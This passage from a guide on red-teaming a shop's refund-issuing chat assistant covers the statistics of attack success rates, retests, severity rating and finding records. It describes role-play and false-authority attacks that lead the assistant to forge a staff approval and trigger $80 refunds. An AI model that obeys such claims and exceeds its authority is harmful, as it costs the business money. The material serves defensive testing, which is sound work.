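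Some applications save storage by keeping traces for only a fraction of their requests. The shop's testers have to turn this sampling off on the test copy before the scan, because nobody can recover the missing traces later.

An outside tester without access to the logs will find it harder to confirm whether an attack worked. They can repeat the attack and check whether the order page in the customer's account changes. That page is better evidence than the chat, but it may lag behind the payment system. The tester can also send the shop the order numbers and the times of the attempts and ask someone there to look them up.

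## How many trials a claim needs

The payment records show three refunds in 200 scan outputs and four in 30 conversations. Whether those are enough trials depends on what the shop wants to claim. It might want to estimate how often the attacks obtain a refund, show that a repaired assistant does better than the old one, or conclude from a retest with no refunds that the assistant is safe to launch. Each claim needs its own calculation, and the safety claim usually needs far more trials than people expect.

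### How often the attacks succeed

Three refunds in 200 outputs is 1.5%, but an identical scan could easily have produced one refund or five. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. If the testers repeated the scan many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

People often calculate the interval as the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the scan, this gives −0.2% to 3.2%. A negative refund rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary, so when a scan happens to find few refunds, the formula also underestimates the variation.

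The Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, avoids this. As NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the US standards institute, explains, it comes from reversing a hypothesis test. It keeps every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and calculates the standard error from that possible rate. Solving for the two ends gives:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

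For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.015 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. Four refunds in 30 conversations give an interval of about 5% to 30%, so the shop knows that the adaptive attack works, but not whether it works one time in 20 or nearly one in three.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the plus-or-minus formula, mainly with large benchmarks in mind. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such intervals are unreliable with little data and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. With only three refunds, the shop should use a Wilson interval.

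### Why 200 outputs may count as 67

The Wilson formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but the scan collected five outputs from each of 40 prompts. Outputs from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so after the first output, testers learn less from the other four than they would from four new prompts.

The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

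Here m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. If ρ is 0, the outputs are unrelated, and if it is 1, all outputs from a prompt have the same result. With five outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 200 outputs provide as much information as about 67 independent ones.

The testers would estimate a correlation of about 0.5 if all three refunds came from one prompt, and close to zero if they came from three different prompts. Three refunds are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the cautious choice is to assume a substantial one.

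*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* shows how to allow for this by replacing n with the effective sample size. With n = 67 instead of 200, the interval for the shop's refund rate widens to about 0.3–8%.

Real evaluations can have even larger design effects. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The questions therefore provided only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would.

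Collecting more outputs from the same prompts helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the scan from five to ten outputs per prompt raises the effective sample size from 67 to 73, while adding 40 new prompts with five outputs each raises it to 133. With only the original 40 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 80, however many outputs the testers collect.

The new prompts also have to use different tricks, because ten rewordings of the same claim to be a manager may succeed or fail together. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all the paraphrases of a question in one group. The shop can group its prompts by trick.

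### Resampling prompts

garak's bootstrap draws individual verdicts, so it gives the shop's 24 hits the same interval, roughly 7.5% to 16.5%, wherever they fall. A bootstrap over prompts draws 40 prompts at random with replacement and takes all five verdicts from each.

This can change the interval a lot. If the 24 hits fall on five prompts, the interval becomes about 2.5% to 22.5%, because the result depends heavily on how often those five prompts appear in the new set. If the hits fall on 24 different prompts, it narrows to about 9% to 15%. The testers can do this with a short script that reads garak's report file. garak's own tool for recalculating intervals can run more iterations, but that doesn't correct for the grouping.

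Bootstrapping works badly for very rare failures. If all three refunds came from one prompt, 36% of the new sets would leave that prompt out, so the interval would start at zero even though the shop has already lost money. If a scan has no refunds, every new set also has none, and the interval runs from zero to zero. The Wilson interval with an effective sample size is the better choice for refunds.

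### From the tested prompts to untested ones

In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluations. The announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The shop similarly has to choose between the refund rate on its 40 prompts and the rate on all prompts of that kind.

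The interval for the 40 prompts reflects only the variation in the assistant's replies. The interval for the wider set is usually wider because the result also depends on which 40 prompts the testers wrote. The design effect and the bootstrap over prompts both apply to the wider set. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the tested questions without differing significantly on the wider set.

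The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models on results from 22 language models. These statistical models estimate each question's difficulty and separate variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. They can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the data. Three refunds are too few for the shop to fit such a model usefully.

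No statistical method can make the tested prompts representative of the messages that dishonest customers will send. The shop's testers didn't draw their prompts at random from those messages, so the results apply only to prompts that the same testers might have written. The PyRIT result is narrower still, because all 30 conversations began with the same garak prompt. Its interval of 5% to 30% describes only attacks with that opening, and the testers would need new conversations to learn about others.

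### Whether two versions differ

Suppose a new system prompt lowers the shop's ASR from 12% (24 hits) to 7% (14 hits). The testers need an interval for the difference to tell whether it could be due to chance.

Suppose the 24 hits fall on nine prompts, with three hits on each of six prompts and two on each of the other three. With the new version, eight of these prompts have one fewer hit and the ninth has two fewer. If the testers treat the two scans as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The interval for the improvement then runs from about −3 to 13 percentage points, so the new version might be worse.

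Miller recommends calculating the difference for each question, then the standard error of those differences. In this example, the interval shrinks to about 2 to 8 points, which is much stronger evidence of a real improvement. Pairing removes the variation between strong and weak prompts, which affects both versions alike. It needs no extra trials if both scans use the same prompts. The ends of the interval are still approximate because so few prompts were affected.

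It is better to choose the number of trials before the scan. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, calculates how many items a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The usual formula for two independent groups gives about 540 outputs per version to distinguish a rate of 12% from one of 7%, and about 1,550 to distinguish 1.5% from 0.5%. A team needs more outputs if they are correlated, though pairing can reduce the number.

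A team that compares many probes will also find differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* adjusts for all the comparisons, including those the user might leave out of the report. The shop could also avoid the problem by naming one main comparison before the scan.

### What a clean run shows

Now suppose that the developers make the server look up approvals, and the retest finds no refunds in 200 outputs. This doesn't prove that the rate is zero. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, start with the chance that n independent trials all pass when the true failure rate is p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

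(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 200 trials, the exact bound is 1.49% and the rule gives 1.5%.

The rule is common in medicine, where few patients in a small trial may have a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no such events to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The shop's testers looked thoroughly, checking the payment records after every attempt. If they had relied on a judge, they would also have had to allow for its errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) derives a test that allows for such errors when checking whether a failure rate is below a limit.

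The table shows what a clean run means if all the outputs are independent:

| Outputs without a refund | Chance of this if the rate were still 1.5% | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one refund in 100 tries at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 3% | 95% |
| 200 | 5% | 1.5% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.001% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 10% |

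The second column assumes that the old rate was exactly 1.5%, so it can overstate how strongly 200 clean outputs support the repair. If the old rate was really 0.5%, the low end of the Wilson interval, a clean run of 200 would occur 37% of the time without any repair.

The testers can avoid this assumption by comparing the two runs directly. If the repair did nothing, each of the three refunds was equally likely to occur in either run of 200, and all three would fall in the first run about 12% of the time. The retest would need about 340 clean outputs to reduce that chance to 5%.

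If the testers repeat the same 40 prompts, the 5% in the table is if anything too high, because a prompt that often obtained refunds before would probably do so again. If they write 40 new prompts and outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 outputs are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. An assistant with an unchanged rate of 1.5% would then have a clean run about 36% of the time, and the upper bound would rise from 1.5% to about 4.5%.

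A retest can need far fewer trials if it concentrates on the attack that worked. If one prompt produced all three refunds, the testers can send it another 20 times. Even if the prompt's true success rate were only 25%, 20 failures in a row would happen 0.3% of the time. Such a run would be good evidence that the repair stops that prompt, but not that it stops other prompts.

If the traces show that the assistant still fills in the approval field and the server rejects every such call, the repair works in those cases. If the assistant never calls the tool during the retest, a clean run doesn't test the server, so the testers can call the tool directly with forged approvals.

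### What persistence does

Even a 1.5% success rate becomes a substantial risk over repeated tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 1.5%, a customer has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 46 tries and a 78% chance in 100. The chance is also 78% that at least one of 100 customers succeeds if each tries once.

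This works only if the tries are independent. If only one of the 40 prompts can get a refund, a customer who keeps repeating one of the other 39 will never succeed.

The last column of the table combines this calculation with the rule of three. After 200 clean outputs, the shop still can't rule out a 78% chance that somebody gets a refund within 100 tries. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, it would need about 5,800 clean independent outputs. The shop should therefore rely mainly on the server's approval check, which doesn't depend on how the model words its reply.

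### Estimating very rare failures

This problem is harder for large providers, because a failure that occurs once in a million replies can still happen every day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

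These shares are accurate only if the judge makes very few errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for 63% of the requests that never drew a harmful reply. The 74% could therefore be too high, though it is unsurprising that rare failures appear only after many attempts.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the original writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version writes it once in ten, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. About 50 occurrences in 500 samples add up to 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives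 the correct rate of one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method can miss failures that the unsafe version seldom produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the unsafe version gives too little probability to one route to failure, a few samples can receive enormous weights and the estimate may collapse. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically give more of the sampling budget to unfinished replies that seem likely, based on signals from inside the model, to end in a failure.

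*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adds that existing methods can estimate zero probability for failures that do occur, and that the right method depends on how a company will use the model. The shop can't use any of these techniques because they need access to the model's internals, and it rents its model and can only read the replies. The techniques also estimate what a model writes, while a refund also depends on the tool and the server.

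### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing ASRs often fails to show which system is safer or which attack is better. An ASR estimates the chance of success for a particular set of goals, conditions and success criteria. Two ASRs are comparable only if these chances are comparable and both tests measure them accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading even with a million patients, and some jailbreak comparisons have the same fault.

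A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 reported attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses per prompt and selected the most promising one, while the second generated only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The gap between the two rates is therefore poor evidence that the first attack is better.

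Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but a new jailbreak should at least do better than repeating the original request.

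The shop's scan and its PyRIT run also allowed different numbers of attempts. Refunds occurred in 1.5% of the scan outputs and 13% of the PyRIT conversations, which could each last up to eight turns. Eight independent attempts at 1.5% would produce at least one refund 11% of the time. The turns of a conversation aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but most of the difference could come from the number of attempts.

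Before comparing two versions of its assistant, the shop should keep four things the same:

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One set may be easier, or may include requests that break no rule |
| Detector or scorer | A stricter one makes the same replies look safer |
| Attempt budget | More outputs or turns give an attack more chances |
| Application settings | A filter, temperature setting or model update may cause the difference |

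To compare two attacks, testers have to change the prompts but should keep the goals the same. They should also check that each goal breaks the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful political requests from a published test set and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case.

Even the same detector can be biased towards one version, for example if a new system prompt makes refusals mention the $80. In another of the paper's examples, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. It makes more false hits on one system and more misses on the other, so the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

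Ordinary confidence intervals leave out error from factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that this omission made the usual standard errors 53% to 70% too small in its safety and ideology tests. Collecting more outputs can make the problem worse, because the interval shrinks while the judge's bias stays the same.

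Testers who only want to show that a failure is possible don't need a comparable ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from that requirement. One $80 payment is enough to show that the check is missing, if the trace shows that the server accepted an approval no employee gave.

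## When the evidence supports a conclusion

One unapproved refund proves that the shop's assistant has a vulnerability, but thousands of clean outputs may not be enough to show that it has none. Testers usually want to report one or more of four conclusions, and each needs different evidence:

| Conclusion | Minimum evidence | What would defeat it | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability exists | One documented case in which the application broke its owner's rule | Something other than the attack caused the effect | "Any customer can do this" |
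| It matters in this application | A realistic attacker can cause a loss that the owner won't accept | Another control stops or reverses the loss | "Critical", because the reply looks alarming |
| The fix works | The original attack and its variants fail on the repaired version, and the attack still works on the old one | A variant succeeds, or the retest never reached the repaired part | "We have fixed prompt injection" |
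| Testing found no serious vulnerability | Agreed coverage, capable testers and a list of what nobody tried | The same testers miss weaknesses that somebody planted | "The application is secure" |

### Proving that a vulnerability exists

The $80 that the server paid on a forged approval is sufficient proof, whatever happened in the other attempts.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes the aim of this step as proving that a vulnerability exists and demonstrating what it exposes. It distinguishes vulnerability scanners, which check only whether a weakness might exist, from penetration tests, which exploit the weakness to confirm it. Similarly, a garak hit indicates only a possible weakness in the shop's refund system, and the payment confirms it.

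The vulnerability could still exist only in the test copy, if the live server looks up approvals and somebody forgot to copy that check to the test server. The testers can find out by comparing the code on the two servers, without attacking the live shop.

Because a model's replies vary, the OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report how often an attack worked instead of a single pass or fail. The shop's model forges an approval only occasionally, but the server accepts every forged approval, so a tester can reliably trigger the payment by calling the refund tool directly with a forged approval.

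AVID, a public database of AI failures, accepts reports of single cases. It has four types of report:

- An Issue is a qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful.
- An Advisory is a qualitative evaluation of several incidents.
- A Measurement has data and a metric.
- A Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

In AVID, one refund would be an Issue, and three refunds in 200 outputs would be a Measurement. The order of the categories reflects how quantitative the evidence is, which has little to do with how serious the failure is. For example, AVID lists a missing authorisation check in the program Lunary as an Advisory and the result of a single garak probe on the model Kimi-K2 as a Measurement.

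AVID also distinguishes a report, which covers one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. The refund alone would be only a report, but the trace shows that the failure will recur because the server never checks for an approval. AVID calls its definition provisional because people still disagree about what an AI vulnerability is.

### Deciding whether it matters

Suppose the shop's payment company holds every refund for a day, and an accountant checks the large ones before the money leaves. The vulnerability still exists, but the shop may lose nothing. To show that the vulnerability matters, the testers would have to find out whether the accountant notices a forged approval, which may look genuine in the accounts.

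Under the OWASP AI Exchange's procedure, an application fails a test if its owner can't accept the harm, given how likely the attack is. If the attack sets off an alert, the owner can take into account how quickly somebody would respond. But testers should assume that attackers already know the prompts that work. A dishonest customer would choose the best of the 40 prompts, so the shop can't treat its 1.5% as the likelihood of an attack succeeding. Under the procedure, a high-impact outcome also shouldn't be dismissed just because testers seldom saw it.

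Microsoft rates the severity of attacks on AI systems mainly by whom they affect and what that person has to do, though it also considers how easy the attack is. A prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if the user doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the user has to click something first. If the attacker can only influence the text of a reply, Microsoft treats this as a content problem and assesses it separately.

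The shop can't adopt this scale unchanged. A forged approval takes money from the shop rather than from another user, so it fits neither of the two upper levels. Microsoft also considers extracting a system prompt out of scope, whatever the prompt contains, but a leak would matter a great deal to a shop that kept a staff discount code there. Microsoft (2023) explained that such exclusions usually apply when the attack affects only the attacker, for example when nobody else sees the manipulated reply, but the refund also affects the shop.

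The OWASP AI Exchange recommends considering how much an agent can do on its own, whether the effects persist between sessions or spread to other agents, and whether anybody can undo them. OWASP is also developing a severity score for agents that includes a factor for mitigations. The shop's assistant doesn't work with other agents, but it can pay without a person's involvement, and money in a dishonest customer's bank account is hard to recover. That is a good reason to rate the refund as severe, even though most attempts fail.

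### Showing that a fix works

The shop's developers have now made the server look up approvals in the staff system. Scarfone and colleagues write that a test team can verify a repair only by running an exact copy of the original test. If the testers also change the prompts or the login, they can't tell whether the repair made the difference, so they try variants after the exact rerun.

The testers should also run the attack against the old version on the same day. If the attack now fails on the old version too, the provider may have updated the model or the test account may have expired, so its failure on the new version wouldn't be evidence that the repair worked. This comparison would take hundreds of attempts for an attack that succeeds 1.5% of the time. Calling the refund tool directly with a forged approval takes only one attempt on each version. The old server should pay the refund,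 and the new one should refuse.

The testers can then try approvals that are missing, invented, already used, meant for another order or valid only for a smaller amount. If the server rejects all five, that is better evidence than the 200 clean outputs from the retest.

The conclusion would not hold if the assistant could pay out money another way, for example through a tool for goodwill payments that doesn't use the new check. The live application may also differ from the one the team tested. Scarfone and colleagues note that administrators sometimes tighten settings for an assessment and restore the old ones afterwards, so somebody at the shop should check the live server after the release.

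They also describe an easier way to verify a repair, in which the responsible staff sign a document listing what they have done, but they warn that relying on this without a technical check is risky. The shop can test its repair with a handful of calls to the refund tool, which takes so little effort that it has no reason to rely on a signature.

Even a successful repair has a narrow effect. The model can still accept a customer's claim to be a manager, so the developers would be wrong to say they have fixed prompt injection.

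### Reporting that testing found nothing serious

If testers find nothing, either the application is sound or the tests were too weak. To help readers judge which is more likely, the OWASP AI Exchange asks teams to define minimum coverage in advance: which parts of the application they will test, how thoroughly, and with how many prompts. It also calls for teams to report the gaps. For applications that retrieve documents, it states that "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety".

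The shop's coverage table after the repair might look like this:

| Route to an unapproved refund | Minimum agreed beforehand | Result so far | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts in the chat | 40 prompts with five outputs each | No refunds in 200 outputs | English only |
| Adaptive conversations | 30 from each of three openings | Not yet run | The whole route |
| Instructions in delivery notes | 40 notes, each confirmed to have reached the model | No refunds | Notes on one order only |
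| Direct calls to the refund tool | Five kinds of invalid approval | The server rejected all five | Approvals changed during the call |
| An employee who approves from the assistant's summary | One tester-day | Not tried | The whole route |

The shop can report that it has repaired the approval check, but with two routes untested, it can't yet report that testing found nothing serious. A bare total such as "240 attacks, no refunds" would hide the two empty rows.

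The results in the table also depend on the testers' skill. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends a team with experience in both AI and offensive security. The shop can test its team by having somebody else plant weaknesses, such as a server that accepts used approvals, in a separate copy of the application. If the testers find eight out of ten, they might find about 80% of similar weaknesses in the real application. But with only ten planted weaknesses, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%, and planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones. The exercise is still worthwhile, because a team that misses most of the planted weaknesses shouldn't report a clean result.

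Planting a weakness also checks the test setup. If the planted weakness leads to a refund that never appears in the log, earlier tests may have looked clean only because the log missed their failures too. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly advises teams to confirm that an application's controls work under normal conditions before attacking them.

When the table is complete, the shop's testers could write that two people with ordinary customer accounts spent nine days on these five routes and found no way to get an unapproved refund. They should add, in the same sentence or the next, that they worked only in English and didn't try attacks that continue over several sessions. A manager may shorten the finding to "the assistant is secure", and the limits are harder to drop when they are close to it.

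### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

A clean scan with fixed prompts is particularly weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. Suppose a customer could word the refund request in 10,000 ways, and ten of them always work. If the testers try 200 at random, they have an 82% chance of missing all ten. The average success rate is 0.1%, but a customer who finds one of the ten gets a refund every time and can post the wording online.

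The customer can use each reply to choose the next message instead of searching at random. The developers may also have tuned their filters on the published prompts that the scanner sends, in which case a clean scan mostly shows that the filters recognise those prompts.

This also happens with defences that researchers design specifically to stop jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues found that stronger attacks get past these defences by adapting to them.

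Automatically rewording or encoding the prompts makes a scan harder to pass, but this has limited value, according to the OWASP AI Exchange. An application that resists such variations will mainly stop people who are playing around. If the possible harm is severe, the application should withstand a deliberate attack.

A clean PyRIT run is better evidence, but only about attackers with similar resources. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a safeguard may hold on the first turn and fail on the tenth or later, and the shop's conversations stop after eight turns. The shop's testers should report that limit with the result.

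The server's approval check doesn't have this weakness, because a customer can't change the staff system's records by finding better words.

### When to stop testing

Testers can always try another prompt, so the team should decide before the first attack what will make it stop testing. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly recommends setting pass marks before testing to prevent "moving goalposts" once the results are in. The team may still revise a pass mark afterwards, making it stricter if the harm turns out to be worse than expected, or looser if the team can justify the change, for instance because somebody has added a control behind the assistant.

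The shop could agree to stop testing when every row of its coverage table has reached the minimum, no finding that could cost it money remains open, and three tester-days have passed without a new weakness. It also needs a time limit, since a difficult application might never meet these conditions.

The three-day condition shows whether testers are finding fewer new weaknesses over time. For example, they might find four in the first three days, one in the next three and none in the three after that. Here too, they should count separate causes instead of hits.

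Yield can also fall because the testers are tired or have run out of ideas. Before stopping, the shop could give a new tester one day with the application. The differences between the professionals in the university network test suggest that a newcomer may well find something.

Reaching a time limit doesn't make the results any better. Scarfone and colleagues point out that assessors often have a fixed period for testing, while real attackers don't. If time runs out before the team finishes its table, the report should list the unfinished rows, and whoever is responsible for the release should decide whether to accept those gaps.

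IMDA suggests that testers who are short of time run the full set of prompts once and repeat only a smaller group, such as those with borderline results. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but the repeated results don't belong in the overall success rate.

### Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

A sceptic could reasonably ask why the shop waits three days and not five. Another team might choose different numbers, test the same assistant and reach the opposite decision. Published guidance doesn't settle the matter:

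| Guidance | Basis for the decision | What the team must decide |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | How quantitative the evidence is | The threshold or test that turns a Measurement into a Detection |
| Scarfone and colleagues | A successful attack that confirms the weakness | How many attempts to make before giving up |
| Microsoft | Security impact, user interaction and ease of attack | How often an attack has to work |
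| OWASP AI Exchange | Harm, likelihood and agreed coverage | How much harm to accept and how much coverage to require |
| IMDA | A threshold that each organisation sets for its own application | The threshold itself |

IMDA rejects a universal baseline because a medical application needs more accuracy than one that answers general enquiries. It does describe Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. Litmus's developers assume that most users are harmless and that no application can stop every creative attack.

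An application could give 80 unsafe responses to those prompts and still pass. For the shop, one of the 80 could be an unapproved refund. To address this, Litmus requires an investigation of even a single failure in a high-stakes category, regardless of the overall score. IMDA calls such limits hard gates. It recommends a threshold of zero known failures for illegal content, but acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases.

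The best reply to the sceptic is that a threshold can follow from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The shop could release an assistant that still has a serious weakness, at a cost of R, or delay a sound one, at a cost of D. If P is the chance that a serious weakness remains, releasing costs P × R on average and delaying costs (1 − P) × D. Releasing is cheaper when:

P < D / (R + D)

Suppose a week's delay costs $2,000 in extra support staff, and a wrong release would cost $38,000 in refunds and repairs. The threshold is then 2,000 / 40,000, or 5%. If a wrong release would cost $198,000 instead, the threshold falls to 1%. The shop can raise the threshold by capping the assistant's total refunds. If the cap keeps the cost of a wrong release to at most $2,000, the shop can release the assistant even if the chance of a remaining weakness is just under 50%.

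Estimating P is harder. Suppose the team thought before testing that the assistant had a 30% chance of a serious weakness, and that its testers would have an 80% chance of finding one if it existed. If they find none, the chance that one remains is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. That is still above 5%, so the shop should test further or introduce the cap. If the testers had only a 50% chance of finding a weakness, the chance that one remains would be about 18%.

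The same reasoning applies to the three days. If a tester-day costs $1,000 and a missed weakness would cost $38,000, another day is worthwhile if it has at least a roughly 3% chance of finding one. Three days without a discovery can't show that the chance is below that. The yield rule is therefore too weak to justify a release without the coverage table.

Some of these inputs are guesses, and the shop may leave out harm to other people. If the assistant leaks a customer's address, the customer suffers most of the harm, so a shop that counts only its own financial losses will test too little. Hard gates exist partly to guard against that.

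The sceptic is right that a threshold copied from somebody else's guide is arbitrary. A threshold calculated from stated costs is easier to defend, because a critic can dispute a specific cost and see how the threshold changes. Even a somewhat arbitrary rule is useful if the team fixes it beforehand, since nobody can then adjust it to fit a launch date.

### The finding record

A finding record should allow someone who wasn't present to repeat the attack and judge the conclusion. For a manual test log, Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machines that sent and received the attack, the tool, the command and any comments. For a language-model application, the record also needs the model version, the system prompt, the filter and temperature settings, and the request identifiers.

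The shop's record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Refund above $50 without staff approval |
| Conclusion | The vulnerability exists in the test copy and matters, because the live server ran the same refund code |
| Attacker | A customer with one ordinary account and access to the chat |
| Rule broken | Refunds above $50 need a person's approval |
| Conditions | Same model version, system prompt, filters and permissions as the live assistant; versions, settings and dates attached |
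| Steps | A role-play or a claim of authority in the chat; exact messages in the restricted log |
| Effect | $80 paid on each of seven test orders, with no approval in the staff system; request identifiers and payment records attached |
| Observed rate | Three of 200 scan outputs; four of 30 conversations of up to eight turns |
| Cause | The model can fill in the approval field, and the server trusts it |
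| Severity | High: a customer can take money without special access, and the shop may not get it back |
| Limits | English only; all 30 conversations had the same opening; the rates don't predict what customers will achieve |
| Recommended fix | Look up every approval in the staff system; review each new tool before release |
| Retest | No refunds in 200 outputs; the server rejected five kinds of invalid approval; adaptive attacks not yet repeated |
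| Status | Repaired, but open until the adaptive retest |

The recommended fix has two parts because Scarfone and colleagues advise looking for root causes in how an organisation works as well as in its software. Somebody at the shop connected a tool that pays out money and did not ask who fills in its approval field. If the shop repairs only this tool, it could make the same mistake with the next one.

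AVID's software can convert garak results into structured reports. A report for the shop would start from the detector's 24 hits, and the testers would have to add the three payments themselves.

Until the repair is live, anyone who reads the record could also use it to steal from the shop. The exact messages should therefore stay in a log that only the testers and the responsible developers can open, and managers should get the version above. If a later attack obtains a refund from the repaired server, the testers should open a new record, because the missing approval check can no longer be the cause.
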